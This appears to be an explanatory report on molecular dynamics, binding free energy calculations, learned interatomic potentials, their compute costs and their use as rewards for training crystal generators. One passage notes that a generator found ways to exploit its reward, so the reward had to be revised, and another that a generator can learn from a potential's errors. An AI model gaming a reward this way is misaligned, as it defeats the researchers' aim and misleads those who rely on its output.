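The step Δt has to be much shorter than the fastest motion in the system. A carbon-hydrogen bond vibrates about once every 11 femtoseconds (fs, 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so the standard step is about 1 fs. In *Comparative Analysis of Relative Ligand Binding Free Energy Simulation Methods*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a 4 fs step in two of their four programs by fixing the lengths of bonds to hydrogen and shifting some mass from heavier atoms onto the hydrogens. Changing the masses slows the vibrations but does not change how often each arrangement of atoms occurs.

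A molecular dynamics run produces a trajectory, a long list of snapshots of the atoms. To predict a measured quantity, the researcher calculates it for each snapshot and takes the average. The average is valid if the run is long enough for the atoms to visit each arrangement about as often as they would in reality, which is in proportion to exp(−U/kT), where U is the arrangement's energy.

### Where the forces come from

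Classical force fields are the fastest source of forces. They add up simple formulas:

U = Σ k_b(r − r₀)² + Σ k_θ(θ − θ₀)² + Σ k_φ[1 + cos(nφ − δ)] + Σ 4ε[(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶] + Σ q_i q_j/(4πε₀r)

The first two sums treat bonds and the angles between them as springs. The next gives the energy of twisting around a bond. The Lennard-Jones term, with σ and ε, pushes atoms apart at short range and pulls them weakly together at slightly longer range. The last sum covers the electrical interaction between fixed charges on the atoms. Developers fit the constants to quantum calculations and experiments. Because the bonds in this model never break, an ordinary force field cannot describe a chemical reaction.

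The weak attractions between molecules largely decide whether a drug binds, but they are the hardest forces to fit because stronger forces obscure them in the quantum data. Blanco-González, Schulze and colleagues (2026, *Training a force field for proteins and small molecules from scratch*) simulated a small protein in water and found that the bond springs exerted an average force of 594 kJ/mol per nanometre on its atoms, compared with 172 from the Lennard-Jones term, which includes the weak attractions.

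Simulations with DFT forces can model bonds breaking and forming, but only for small systems and short times. Learned potentials are faster than DFT but slower than classical force fields. On molecules held out of training, the median error in the forces, measured against DFT, was 40 kJ/mol per nanometre for MACE-OFF23, a learned potential. It was 398 for Garnet, a classical force field, and 1,104 for OpenFF, a widely used free one. Blanco-González and colleagues, who trained Garnet, still consider learned potentials too slow for routine simulations of proteins.

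Matching DFT more closely does not guarantee a better match with experiment. Blanco-González and colleagues also simulated 12 liquids whose densities are known. Garnet's typical error was 0.13 g/mL, while OpenFF's was only 0.041 g/mL, even though OpenFF's forces were nearly three times further from DFT. OpenFF's developers had fitted it to measured heats of vaporization for many liquids, while Garnet's training included such data for only three molecules.

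### What motion adds to an energy

In MD, temperature sets the average kinetic energy of the atoms, which is 3/2 kT each. MD can therefore give a material's volume at each temperature, while a static relaxation gives only one volume. Density can change substantially with temperature. *Errors that matter* (2026), a paper that calibrates learned potentials on experiments, lists the measured density of liquid sodium as 0.928 g/cm³ at 378 K and 0.823 g/cm³ at 823 K, a drop of 11%.

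Molecular dynamics gives the diffusion coefficient D from the average squared distance that atoms move, which grows as 6Dt over a long run, where t is time. If the ions in a battery material move independently, their conductivity is Nq²D/(VkT), for N ions of charge q in a volume V at temperature T, where k is Boltzmann's constant.

Researchers often find a melting point by simulating solid and liquid side by side in one box and checking which grows at each temperature. Heating a perfect crystal until it melts overestimates the melting point, because melting normally starts at a surface and the simulated crystal has none.

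Simulating motion also makes it possible to estimate free energy, which combines a system's energy with its entropy, roughly the number of arrangements open to it. Free energy determines which phase is stable at a given temperature and how strongly two molecules bind. A drug that fits a protein snugly may lose so much freedom of movement that it binds weakly despite a favourable energy.

### Free energy perturbation

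For a system at fixed temperature and volume, the free energy is

F = −kT ln Z, with Z = ∫ exp(−U(x)/kT) dx.

The integral runs over every arrangement x of all the atoms, far too many to add up. The difference between two similar systems, A and B, is much easier to get. If ΔU = U_B − U_A is the difference in energy for the same arrangement, then

Z_B/Z_A = ∫ exp(−ΔU/kT) · [exp(−U_A/kT)/Z_A] dx.

The part in square brackets is the probability of finding system A in arrangement x. The whole integral is therefore an average over a simulation of A, which gives

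ΔF = −kT ln⟨exp(−ΔU/kT)⟩_A.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, calls this identity, derived by Robert Zwanzig, the foundation of the field. The researcher simulates only A and, for each snapshot, calculates how much the energy would change if A were instantly replaced by B.

The formula is exact, but rare snapshots can dominate the average. Suppose ΔU is +2 kcal/mol in 99% of snapshots and −2 kcal/mol in the other 1%. At 300 K, kT is about 0.6 kcal/mol, so each common snapshot contributes 0.035 to the average and each rare one contributes 29. The average is 0.32 and ΔF is 0.68 kcal/mol. A short run that missed the rare snapshots would give 2.0 kcal/mol, an error larger than chemical accuracy.

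Researchers reduce this problem by going from A to B in small stages. They define a mixed energy U(λ) = (1 − λ)U_A + λU_B and run a separate simulation at each of a dozen or so values of λ between 0 and 1. Neighbouring stages are similar enough that snapshots from one are typical of the next.

### Comparing two drugs

Thrombin is an enzyme that makes blood clot, and Lee and colleagues used two of its inhibitors, labelled 6e and 6b, to show how such a calculation works. The aim is the difference in binding free energy between them, ΔΔG. Simulating each molecule as it leaves the protein and returns would take far too long. But a free energy difference depends only on the start and end states, so the program can take a route that no chemist could. It turns 6e into 6b inside the protein, does the same in plain water, and subtracts:

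ΔΔG = ΔG_protein(6e → 6b) − ΔG_water(6e → 6b).

Atoms common to both molecules share a single set of positions throughout. Both versions of the differing part are present from the start, and raising λ fades one out while fading the other in. Using the program Amber, Lee and colleagues simulated 12 values of λ for 5 nanoseconds each, once in the protein and once in water. The whole calculation covered 120 nanoseconds, or 30 million steps of 4 femtoseconds, and they ran it four times. They then checked that simulations at neighbouring values of λ had enough arrangements of the atoms in common, and that the estimate was the same whether they added data forward from the start of the run or backward from the end.

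In a hypothetical example, if changing the first molecule into the second raised the free energy by 5.0 kcal/mol in the protein and 6.2 kcal/mol in water, ΔΔG would be −1.2 kcal/mol, and the second molecule would bind about 7.5 times more strongly.

### How well the predictions match measured binding

Early calculations of this kind had errors of 2 to 3 kcal/mol, according to *The dawn of alchemical free-energy methods in biomolecular simulations* (2025), a history of the field. Drug companies needed accuracy of about 1 kcal/mol to decide which molecules to make next.

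In *The maximal and current accuracy of rigorous protein-ligand binding free energy calculations*, Ross, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested FEP+, the program most used in industry, on 1,237 compounds and about 50 proteins. The team worked at Schrödinger, which sells FEP+. They predicted the difference in binding free energy between pairs of compounds on the same protein and compared the predictions with published measurements. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) was 1.25 kcal/mol. Of the 13,732 predicted differences, 57.5% were within 1 kcal/mol of experiment and 12.9% were off by more than 2.

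They also collected cases in which two different assays had measured the same compounds. The assays disagreed by 0.91 kcal/mol, about four times the spread from repeating a single assay (0.23). In the worst case, two techniques disagreed by more than 2.5 kcal/mol on inhibitors of the enzyme carbonic anhydrase, which is larger than FEP+'s error on any series. In an earlier study, one compound stuck to glass containers but not to plastic ones, which distorted its apparent strength.

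Part of the 1.25 therefore comes from measurement error. If the two assays are equally accurate and their errors are independent, each is about 0.64 kcal/mol from the true difference, and FEP+ is about 1.1. The gap is clearer in ranking. FEP+ and experiment put about three quarters of pairs in the same order, while two assays did so for about 85%.

These results are for compounds whose binding was already known, and the team had carefully prepared the inputs for each protein. Newer benchmarks are closer to everyday use. OpenFE (2025), a consortium that develops free software for these calculations, tested its program with default settings on more than 1,700 compounds. *Open Free Energy Delivers Industry-Validated Accuracy Across 15 Pharmaceutical Companies* (2026) reports that fifteen drug companies took part and ran blind tests on their own unpublished data. OpenFE reports that its program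 ranks compounds almost as well as the best commercial programs. Its errors are larger, however. On eight of the public sets, Blanco-González and colleagues give an RMSE of 1.50 kcal/mol for OpenFE and 1.15 for FEP+.

| What was compared with measured binding | Proteins | Size of test | RMSE (kcal/mol) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second assay | – | 1,867 compounds | 0.91 | Ross and colleagues |
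| FEP+, prepared by hand | about 50 | 1,237 compounds | 1.25 | Ross and colleagues |
| Four programs, similar force fields | 8 | 80 pairs | 1.24–1.44 | Lee and colleagues |
| OpenFE, default settings | 8 | 8 compound series | 1.50 | Blanco-González and colleagues |
| OpenFE program with Garnet | 8 | 8 compound series | 1.66 | Blanco-González and colleagues |

Simulation still ranks compounds better than at least one prominent learned model. *Ruby* (2026), a paper on predicting drug potency, scored several methods on OpenFE's public set. The average correlation with experiment was 0.72 for FEP+ and 0.65 for OpenFE, which both use simulation, and 0.56 for Boltz-2, a neural network that predicts binding strength without it.

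A program with a small average error can also be useless for ranking compounds. Lee and colleagues tested their four programs on 13 compounds that bind the glucocorticoid receptor, the protein that responds to cortisol. The average errors were low, at 0.63 to 0.98 kcal/mol, but the predictions had almost no correlation with the measurements (R² of 0.05 or less). All 13 compounds bind with similar strength, so predicting the same value for every one would also have given a low error.

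Relative calculations work best for molecules that share a core. Their errors approach 1 kcal/mol only if the molecules also carry the same electric charge, according to *Estimation of Absolute Binding Free Energies for Drugs That Bind Multiple Proteins*. This further limits their use for checking AI proposals, because a generative model may propose molecules with nothing in common. An absolute calculation needs no comparison between molecules. It gradually turns off a single molecule's interactions with its surroundings, once in the protein and once in water. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and large-scale benchmarks of a protein–ligand absolute binding free energy toolkit*, did this for 859 compounds and 43 proteins with no adjustments for individual proteins. Their ranking of the compounds was close to FEP+'s in quality, but no better.

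### Sampling error and force error

A prediction can be wrong because the forces are inaccurate or because the run was too short to visit all the arrangements that matter. A longer run reduces the sampling error but not the force error. Repeating a run from different random starts shows some of the sampling error, and changing only the force field shows the effect of the forces.

In some cases, sampling is the largest source of error. In the absolute calculations, Liu and colleagues found that repeated runs differed by about 1.5 kcal/mol, which for some proteins was as large as the whole range of binding strengths among the compounds, so they averaged three runs per compound. Bhati, Wan and Coveney (2024), in *Equilibrium and Nonequilibrium Ensemble Methods*, also averaged many runs and reported errors below 1 kcal/mol on 219 complexes. For the enzyme PTP1B, one of Lee and colleagues' programs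 simulated all the compounds in a single run and was off by 12.17 kcal/mol on average, because the compounds were too different for the run to move between them. Splitting them into two groups cut the error to 1.27 kcal/mol with the same force field.

Repetition helps much less in the relative calculations. Lee and colleagues found that averaging four runs instead of one reduced the average error by only 5 to 10%, for example from 1.07 to 0.96 kcal/mol. Averaging four runs would halve any random error, so most of the remaining error is common to all four.

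That common part may not be force error, because runs that start from the same structure can get stuck in the same place. Ross and colleagues found that part of some compounds that bind the protein MCL1 did not flip during the simulation. Adding the flipped orientation by hand lowered the error for that protein from 1.41 to 1.24 kcal/mol. The starting information can also be wrong. For the protein TNKS2, it was unclear whether some compounds carried an extra hydrogen ion. Including both forms lowered the error from 2.10 to 1.60 kcal/mol, with no change in the force field.

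Tests that replace only the forces have found small effects so far. *QuantumBind-RBFE* (2025) used a learned potential for the drug molecule. For the protein BACE, the RMSE was 0.99 kcal/mol, compared with 1.07 for GAFF2, a free classical force field, and 0.87 for OPLS4, the classical force field that FEP+ uses. The uncertainty ranges overlap. *Evaluating Electrostatic Embedding MLIP/MM for Relative Binding Free Energy Calculations* (2026) adds a more realistic electrical interaction between the part modeled with a learned potential and its surroundings. On TYK2, a rigid protein that developers often use for testing, it improved on GAFF2 by every measure of accuracy.

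*Current State of Open Source Force Fields in Protein–Ligand Binding Affinity Predictions* compared six force fields on 22 proteins. It notes that some analyses estimate sampling, force field and experimental errors to be similar in size, but that the sizes are generally unknown and probably vary from case to case.

Some force errors appear only in long simulations. In tests by Blanco-González and colleagues, the Garnet force field kept four folded proteins stable for 5 microseconds but made naturally unfolded proteins too compact. The popular Amber14SB force field made them even more compact. The researchers suggest that developers who adjust force fields by hand may favour settings that keep proteins folded.

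### Learned potentials against measured materials

Developers usually judge learned potentials against DFT, which doesn't show how well they predict experiments. In *UniFFBench*, Mannan, Bihani and colleagues (2025) simulated about 1,500 minerals with known structures for 50 picoseconds each, using six learned potentials intended for the whole periodic table. ORB and MatterSim completed every run. CHGNet and M3GNet failed on more than 85%, meaning that the simulation broke down or missed a measured value by more than 100%. A small force error at the start of a run did not predict whether it would finish.

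The four most stable potentials had average density errors of about 10% or less, but Mannan and colleagues consider only 2 to 3% acceptable. Two newer potentials trained on much more data, UMA and MACE-OMAT, completed every run but still missed the density by 5.3% and 6.9%. Some of this error probably comes from DFT. PBE's typical error in lattice spacing is 0.062 Å, or about 1.4% of a 4.5 Å spacing. That changes the density by about 4%, which is more than the acceptable error. Errors were two to three times larger for minerals with site disorder, which are rare in the training data.

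Stiffness was harder to predict. It depends on how the forces change as the crystal deforms, and the potentials are not trained on that directly. For 100 minerals with measured stiffness, most of the stable potentials were off by 20 to 25% for stretching along a crystal axis and by more for shear. ORB, one of the best on density, was off by more than 80% on every component. This may be because it predicts forces directly instead of computing them as the slope of an energy. UMA's error in the overall shear stiffness was 77%. A verifier that scored materials on stiffness could therefore be badly wrong even if its potential predicted density well.

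### The limit on time

Every step of a simulation needs the positions from the step before, so one long run cannot be divided into time segments that are computed in parallel. More processors can make each step faster, up to a point, or run many separate simulations. The table shows how long a run would take on a computer that completes 1,000 steps of 1 fs per second.

| Simulated time | Steps | Computing time |
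|---|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | 10⁶ | 17 minutes |
| 1 microsecond | 10⁹ | 12 days |
| 1 millisecond | 10¹² | 32 years |
| 1 second | 10¹⁵ | 32,000 years |

The energy barriers in a material limit what a molecular dynamics simulation can show. An atom in a crystal site vibrates about 10¹³ times a second, and each vibration has probability exp(−Eₐ/kT) of carrying it over a barrier of height Eₐ. At room temperature, an atom facing a 0.3 eV barrier escapes about every 12 nanoseconds, often enough to observe in a simulation. With a 0.5 eV barrier, it escapes about every 30 microseconds, and with a 1 eV barrier, about every two hours.

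Most solid-state synthesis involves heating powders for hours while atoms cross many such barriers. A crystal can take days to grow, and a solar-cell material may degrade over years. Direct simulation cannot reach any of these timescales, even with perfect forces. The same problem arises with proteins, since a strongly bound drug may take minutes or hours to come loose. Simulations that turn one drug into another by an unphysical route do so partly to avoid that wait.

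Researchers often get around the limit by simulating diffusion in hot materials and extrapolating to room temperature. At 1,000 K, the ion with the 0.5 eV barrier moves about every 30 picoseconds. The extrapolation fails if the material melts, changes phase or conducts by a different route at the higher temperature. Other methods push the atoms over a barrier along a chosen path, which works if the researcher already knows the path.

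## What does a simulated check cost, and how much do learned potentials save?

In *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026) used a learned potential to score 48,000 proposed crystals during one training run, which took about eight hours on a single graphics processor (GPU). The same checks with DFT could have taken about 1.7 million core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core working for one hour). On stability, the best learned potentials now differ from DFT by less than DFT's own error in most cases. They are weaker on properties that depend on how forces change as atoms move, and on arrangements of atoms unlike those in their training data.

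### How cost grows with the number of atoms

A DFT program has to keep the orbitals of its fictitious electrons independent of one another, which requires comparing every pair of orbitals at every grid point. The numbers of orbitals and grid points both grow in proportion to the number of atoms N, so this step takes time proportional to N³. The standard reference method, a form of coupled cluster theory called CCSD(T), has a step that runs over combinations of seven orbitals, so its running time grows as N⁷. In a learned potential, each atom interacts only with neighbours a few ångströms away, so the running time grows in proportion to N.

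| Method | Growth | Twice the atoms | Ten times the atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned potential | N | 2 times the cost | 10 times |
| DFT with PBE or r2SCAN | N³ | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| Coupled cluster, CCSD(T) | N⁷ | 128 times | 10 million times |

If a coupled cluster calculation takes an hour for a molecule of 10 atoms, it takes about five days for 20 atoms and nearly two years for 40. For small crystals, DFT time grows a little more slowly than the table suggests, at first more like N², because the program repeats the calculation for a set of sample waves and a larger cell needs fewer of them.

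### What one check costs

Computing time depends on the hardware, the program and the settings, so any typical figure is rough. In *Proof-Carrying Materials*, an audit of learned potentials, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) used PBE to calculate the energy and forces once for each of 18 crystals of 4 to 12 atoms. The 18 runs took 47 minutes in total on eight cores, or about 0.35 core-hours each.

At that rate, a relaxation takes 7 core-hours if the program moves the atoms 20 times and 35 if it moves them 100 times. Later moves usually take less time, because the program can start from the previous electron density.

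Phonons, the vibrations of a crystal, require many more calculations. The program shifts one atom slightly in an enlarged cell, computes the forces on all the others, and repeats this for other atoms and directions. Vriza, Kornu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agentic AI framework for end-to-end atomistic simulations*, used 192 shifted structures for gold, which matches moving each of 32 atoms both ways along three axes. All atoms in a gold crystal are equivalent, so one shift would have been enough if the program had used the symmetry. The extra calculations hardly mattered because they used a fast classical potential. A compound with eight inequivalent atoms needs up to 48 shifts, and with DFT each would take about 22 core-hours in a 64-atom cell if compute time grows as N².

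Binding free energy calculations use classical force fields. The thrombin comparison by Lee and colleagues took 30 million steps, or 120 nanoseconds, for one pair of drugs. A modern GPU simulates a few hundred nanoseconds a day for a protein in water, so this would take around half a day, and the four repeats two days. Learned potentials are much slower. Shintani and colleagues measured 0.41 seconds per force evaluation for 12,288 atoms of water with their potential, PFP v9, on one GPU. At that speed, 30 million steps would take 142 days, and most simulations of a protein in water contain more atoms.

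| Check | Method | Force evaluations | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxing an 8-atom crystal | DFT with PBE | 20–100 | 7–35 core-hours |
| Phonons of the same crystal, no symmetry | DFT with PBE | 48, on 64 atoms | 1,100 core-hours |
| Binding difference between two drugs | Force field | 30 million | 12 GPU-hours |
| The same difference | Learned potential | 30 million | 3,400 GPU-hours or more |

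The DFT rows are estimates scaled from Basu and Chakraborty's timings, and r2SCAN would multiply them by about four.

### The budget of a training run

Prakash and colleagues trained their generator for 750 rounds. In each round it proposed 64 crystals, and the verifier relaxed each one for up to 100 steps with UMA, a learned potential from Meta, before scoring its stability and novelty. The whole run checked 48,000 crystals, using at most 4.8 million force evaluations. It took eight hours, or 0.6 seconds per crystal, including the time spent generating the crystals and updating the model.

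With DFT at 0.35 core-hours per evaluation, 4.8 million evaluations take about 1.7 million core-hours, or a week on a 10,000-core cluster. At assumed prices of 4 cents per core-hour and $5 per GPU-hour, DFT would cost $67,000 and the learned potential $40. The DFT figure could be several times too high, because many relaxations finish early, or several times too low, because some of the generated crystals had up to 20 atoms. Researchers also usually train more than once. Prakash and colleagues revised their reward several times after the generator found ways to exploit it, and each revision required another run.

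*Riemannian Flow Models with Reinforcement Learning for Molecular Crystal Structure Prediction* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for molecular crystals. It describes DFT as the most reliable reward but too hard to scale to RL, so it uses UMA instead. The paper acknowledges that this setup is partly circular, because UMA was also used to relax the structures in one of the training sets.

Checking a sample of crystals with DFT takes a manageable amount of compute. Prakash and colleagues recalculated 90 crystals from several of their runs with DFT, and 67 of these had enough known competing phases to judge. UMA and DFT agreed on whether the crystal lay within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull in 63 of the 67 cases, and their energies above the hull differed by 16 meV per atom on average. The difference was much larger for some crystals, such as the cobalt–holmium compound Co₁₀Ho, which was 0.101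 eV per atom above the hull according to UMA and 0.283 according to DFT.

### How a learned potential is trained

A learned potential writes the total energy as a sum over atoms, E = Σ εᵢ, where a neural network computes each εᵢ from the elements and positions of the neighbours. In most models, the forces are the slope of this energy. Training adjusts the network to reduce a weighted sum of squared errors against DFT:

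loss = w_E (E − E_DFT)² + w_F Σ |Fᵢ − Fᵢ,DFT|² + a similar term for stress.

Forces supply most of the information. A DFT calculation on 8 atoms gives one energy and 24 force components.

The choice of training structures matters as much as their number. Shintani and colleagues trained PFP v9 on 60 million PBE calculations (some with a Hubbard U), 6 million r2SCAN calculations and 6 million calculations on molecules with a hybrid functional. A label sets which kind of calculation the network imitates, so it can learn general chemistry from the PBE data and finer corrections from the r2SCAN and hybrid data, which take more compute to produce. They also included disordered structures from high-temperature simulations of random mixtures of elements. These look nothing like real materials, but the network learns about unusual arrangements of atoms from them.

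Generating the training data takes far more computing time than any single use of the potential. OMat24, an open dataset from Meta, contains 118 million DFT calculations. At 0.35 core-hours each, they would take about 41 million core-hours, as much as 25 RL runs scored directly with DFT. The true total is probably higher because many of the cells are larger. Researchers run these calculations once, and anyone can then use the potential.

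A learned potential inherits the errors of the DFT calculations it is trained on, which limits its accuracy. PFP v9 is close to that limit. For crystals of elements that the previous version already covered, its average error in formation energy against experiment is 81 meV per atom, compared with 80 for the r2SCAN calculations themselves. For crystals containing newly added elements, mostly rare earths, the errors are 93 and 84. Improving on that limit requires better reference data, from a better functional, a more exact method or experiment.

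### Current models and their ranking

UMA, MACE (from a group led from Cambridge), Orb (from Orbital Materials) and MatterSim (from Microsoft) are among the best-known general-purpose potentials. Researchers usually compare such models on Matbench Discovery, a public ranking that tests whether a potential can tell which of a large set of hypothetical crystals DFT places on the hull. The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of crystals the model flags as stable that are stable) with recall (the share of stable crystals that the model flags), and a perfect score is 1.

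In 2025, CHGNet, an early general-purpose potential, scored about 0.6, MatterSim and a version of MACE scored about 0.85, and Orb-v3 scored about 0.9. By November 2026, the top score was 0.935, according to *ILMlip* (2026), which introduces a family of fast potentials that score from 0.75 for the smallest to 0.91 for the largest. *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials* (2026) reports 0.910 for Tuga-FF, with an average energy error of 20 meV per atom.

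These errors are small compared with those of DFT. If PBE has an error of about 70 meV per atom on decomposition energies and the potential adds an independent error of 20, the combined error is √(70² + 20²), or about 73. Replacing DFT with a good potential therefore loses very little accuracy for an average crystal.

A high F1 can mislead, because it depends on how many of the tested crystals are stable. The crystals Tuga-FF accepts are about six times as likely to be stable as random ones. Together with an F1 of 0.91, this implies that around 15% of the test crystals are stable, and that the potential wrongly accepts about 1.6% of the unstable ones. If a generator proposed 1,000 crystals, of which only 10 were stable, the potential would accept 9 of the stable crystals and 16 of the unstable ones at the same error rates, so only about 37% of the crystals it accepted would be stable.

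The ranking also tests how well models predict heat conduction through the crystal, which depends on how forces change as atoms move. The leading model, DPA-4.1-MAX-OAM-PFT, has an error of 0.08, where 0 is perfect. The error is 0.22 for the largest *ILMlip* model, 0.63 for one of the small ones and 0.38 for Tuga-FF. A fast model may therefore be accurate enough to screen for stability but still predict thermal conductivity poorly.

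Users simulate more than relaxed crystals, so the ranking now has separate scores for molecular dynamics and for pairs of atoms at different distances. According to *FACTO* (2026), which introduces another family of fast potentials, both scores include running time. On the same GPU, PFP v9 was three to four times faster than SevenNet-Omni, a public potential trained on r2SCAN data, and could handle five to ten times as many atoms.

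### Known failures

Potentials trained mostly on relaxed crystals tend to underestimate the energy of distorted arrangements. Shintani and colleagues cite earlier findings that such models underestimate the energies of surfaces and defects and the barriers that ions cross. Ions then appear too mobile, which could make a battery material look much better than it is. Because these potentials account only for nearby atoms, they also cannot properly describe charged defects or a liquid electrolyte next to a charged electrode.

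Basu and Chakraborty report a much worse failure, a stability screen of 25,000 crystals that missed 93% of the stable ones. That figure is only for CHGNet v0.3.0, a 2023 model. They also tested MACE-MP medium, from about the same time, and a TensorNet model trained on data from early 2025. None of the three is near the top of the ranking in late 2026.

In the audit, six search methods, including language models, proposed combinations of features such as the heaviest element and the number of atoms. For each proposal, a program found the nearest entry in the benchmark and compared CHGNet's result with DFT's. Failures were easy to find because 93.2% of the entries counted as failures. Random search found a failure 86% of the time. Language models found one 86 to 100% of the time, but they found only 5 to 30 distinct materials, compared with 123 for random search.

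The 93% figure is doubtful. Together with the reported precision of 0.47, it implies an F1 of about 0.12, but CHGNet scores about 0.6 in Matbench Discovery on the same collection of crystals. The audit also lists CHGNet errors of 9 to 10 eV per atom for ordinary alloys such as brass. These errors are more than twice the energy that holds such an alloy together, which Vriza and colleagues calculate as 3.97 eV per atom for nickel–copper. Errors this large suggest that the comparison mixed energies with different zero points.

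The audit's force tests have a different problem, because they can count accurate predictions as failures. Basu and Chakraborty placed atoms at artificial positions in cells of realistic volume and counted a failure whenever a potential predicted a force above 50 eV/Å. By this rule, CHGNet failed on 31% of 5,000 compositions, MACE on 73% and TensorNet on 76%. But when they ran DFT on 18 such structures, it gave forces between 61 and 2,222 eV/Å, so DFT itself would have failed on all 18. The rule also doesn't predict stability. In a set of 10,000 crystals, 57% were stable according to DFT, and so were 56% of those that CHGNet passed.

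In the DFT comparison, CHGNet's largest forces on the 18 crowded structures were too small by a median factor of about 12. A potential that greatly underestimates the repulsion between crowded atoms is risky as a reward, because a generator may propose such structures. The audit doesn't show whether newer models have the same weakness.

### Many cheap checks or a few accurate ones

As with the binding calculations, repeating a check removes only its random error. If a check has a fixed error b and a random error with standard deviation σ, the mean squared error after averaging n repeats is

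b² + σ²/n.

A learned potential gives the same answer every time it relaxes the same crystal from the same starting point, so the spread between runs (σ) is zero and repeating the calculation doesn't change the error.

Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem for RL systems that learn from fast substitutes for physical simulators, in *On the Computational Limits of AI4S-RL*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They ask how many simulator calls, N, an agent needs to estimate the value of its actions to within an error ε. Errors in the substitute do not average out as N grows, so its accuracy limits what the agent can learn.

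They also found that the finest settings were not the most efficient. In the standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the agent needed the fewest samples when its grid was 1.5 to 2 times as coarse as the simulator's. They estimate that poor settings raise the number of samples needed from N to about N^1.6. Their published results show a smaller increase, with the worst setting needing about ten times as many samples as the best for a simple table-based learner and 3.5 times as many for a neural network.

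Shen and colleagues studied the cart and a fusion reactor's plasma, so their optimal ratios don't apply directly to a crystal, but the argument about fixed errors still holds. It suggests using a fast potential until its error is small compared with DFT's, then using the remaining compute to run a more accurate method on the candidates that matter.

In the run by Prakash and colleagues, the potential could screen all 48,000 crystals and DFT could recheck the best 480. If each recheck started from the relaxed structure and needed ten moves, the rechecks would take about 1,700 core-hours in total, a thousandth of the compute needed to use DFT throughout. But a check at the end cannot undo what the generator has already learned from the potential's errors.

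Adding more potentials of the same kind helps less. In *ILMlip*, averaging five models raised F1 by only 0.009 and took five times the compute. Choosing which candidates to recheck is also hard to do well. Basu and Chakraborty trained a classifier to spot risky compositions and used it to pick 130 of 647 possible thermoelectric materials for DFT, but most of the gain came from running DFT rather than from the classifier. The screen found 306 of the 488 stable materials with the classifier's picks, 296 when the 130 were chosen at random, and 253 with no DFT.

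### The labour of running simulations

A simulated check takes labour as well as computing time. A researcher has to build the structure, find a suitable potential, write input files, submit jobs to a cluster, repair failed runs and analyse the output. AI agents now do much of this work. *Science Done on a Machine by a Machine* (Dral, Nawaz and Ullah, 2026) counts 61 agent systems for atomistic simulation by August 2026, up from 4 at the end of 2024.

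One of them comes from Argonne National Laboratory. *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026), the laboratory's announcement, presents it as a way to make molecular dynamics easier to use. In the system Vriza and colleagues describe, an administrator agent takes a request in ordinary language and passes tasks to specialist agents. One builds the crystal, another searches the web for a potential, and others write the input, run it on the cluster and analyse the results. If a run fails, a reviewer agent reads the error log and corrects the input. To estimate a melting point, the system uses a vision model to classify images of the simulated atoms by whether half of the crystal has melted.

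The team compared the agents with a human expert on gold, iron, titanium, silicon and two alloys. The calculated cohesive energies were identical for five of the six materials and differed by 0.018% for the gold–copper alloy. But the expert started from the structures and potentials that the agents had chosen, so the comparison did not test the choice of potential, which Vriza and colleagues say affects the results most and still requires human judgement. The team also did not measure how many hours of work the agents saved.

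Agents can also agree with an expert when both make the same mistake. For titanium, the agents and the expert both reported cell edges of a = 2.964 Å and b = 2.567 Å at an angle of 120°. In a hexagonal crystal these two edges must be equal. The second number is 2.964 × sin 120°, the height of the simulation box rather than the length of the edge.

Agents are much more reliable on single steps than on whole projects. Dral and colleagues report that Aitomia, their first system, completed 99.6% of single calculations but only 70.9% and 45.6% of tasks that demanded more independence. At 99.6% per step, a ten-step project would still succeed 96% of the time, so most of these failures probably came from planning and judgement rather than from running the calculations. *El Agente Potente* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes a system that limits this risk for standard workflows by having the language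 model only plan and direct the work, while ordinary programs do the calculations and check them. A separate coding agent handles unusual tasks.

Agents that save labour can increase the demand for computing. Dral and colleagues observe that an agent runs more calculations than a person would and quickly reruns failed ones with new settings, and that the language model adds a cost for every token. Their group limits the token cost by running an open-weight model on its own hardware for routine work and calling the strongest commercial models only for critical steps.

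## How is a simulation turned into a reward?

Training a generator with a simulator requires a rule that turns the energy the simulator returns into one number per proposal, and a second rule that turns those numbers into changes in the generator. Prakash and colleagues published an example of both in October 2026. Their training run raised the share of proposed crystals that were new and within 0.1 eV per atom of the convex hull from 13.4% to 45.5%, but the share that lay on the hull did not rise.

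### One round of training

The generator, OMatG, was pretrained on MP-20, a set of small crystals from the Materials Project. It starts with atoms at random positions in a random cell, with every element hidden. Over 63 steps, it moves the atoms and reshapes the cell. During these steps it also picks each atom's element at random, according to a list of probabilities, and never changes it afterward.

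Each of the 750 training rounds works as follows:

1. The generator takes four random starting points and makes 16 crystals from each. The 16 differ because every step includes some chance.
2. UMA relaxes each crystal, adjusting the cell as well as the atoms.
3. A program computes the energy above the hull, using a hull built from UMA's own energies.
4. The program compares the relaxed crystal with known crystals and with the rest of the batch, which gives scores for novelty and diversity.
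5. The training procedure combines the scores into a reward and updates the generator.

The order of steps 2 and 4 matters because relaxation typically moved the atoms by about 1 Å. A score taken before relaxation would mostly have measured how rough the initial geometry was. At most 0.2% of structures matched a known crystal before relaxation, compared with 4 to 13% after, so without relaxation almost every proposal would have earned full credit for novelty.

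### The reward formula

The reward for one crystal is

r = r_pen + c_occ [r_stab + r_creat − r_pen] + 0.4 r_mmd.

- **r_stab** is minus the energy above the hull in eV per atom, cut off at −1. A crystal on or slightly below the hull scores 0.
- **r_creat** is 1 if the crystal matches neither the training set nor an earlier crystal in the batch, 0 if it matches both, and in between if it matches only one.
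- **r_pen** is a fixed penalty level of −1.
- **c_occ** discourages repetition. It is 1 if up to three of the 16 crystals in a group share a composition, and it falls steadily to 0 at six.
- **r_mmd** runs from 0 to 1. It is high if the crystal's composition helps the batch cover the same range of chemistry as the training set.

Suppose the generator proposes the invented compound A₃B, which lies 0.05 eV per atom above its hull. The structure is new, four crystals in the group have this composition (so c_occ is 2/3), and r_mmd is 0.5. Then

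r = −1 + (2/3) × [−0.05 + 1 + 1] + 0.4 × 0.5 = −1 + 1.30 + 0.20 = 0.50.

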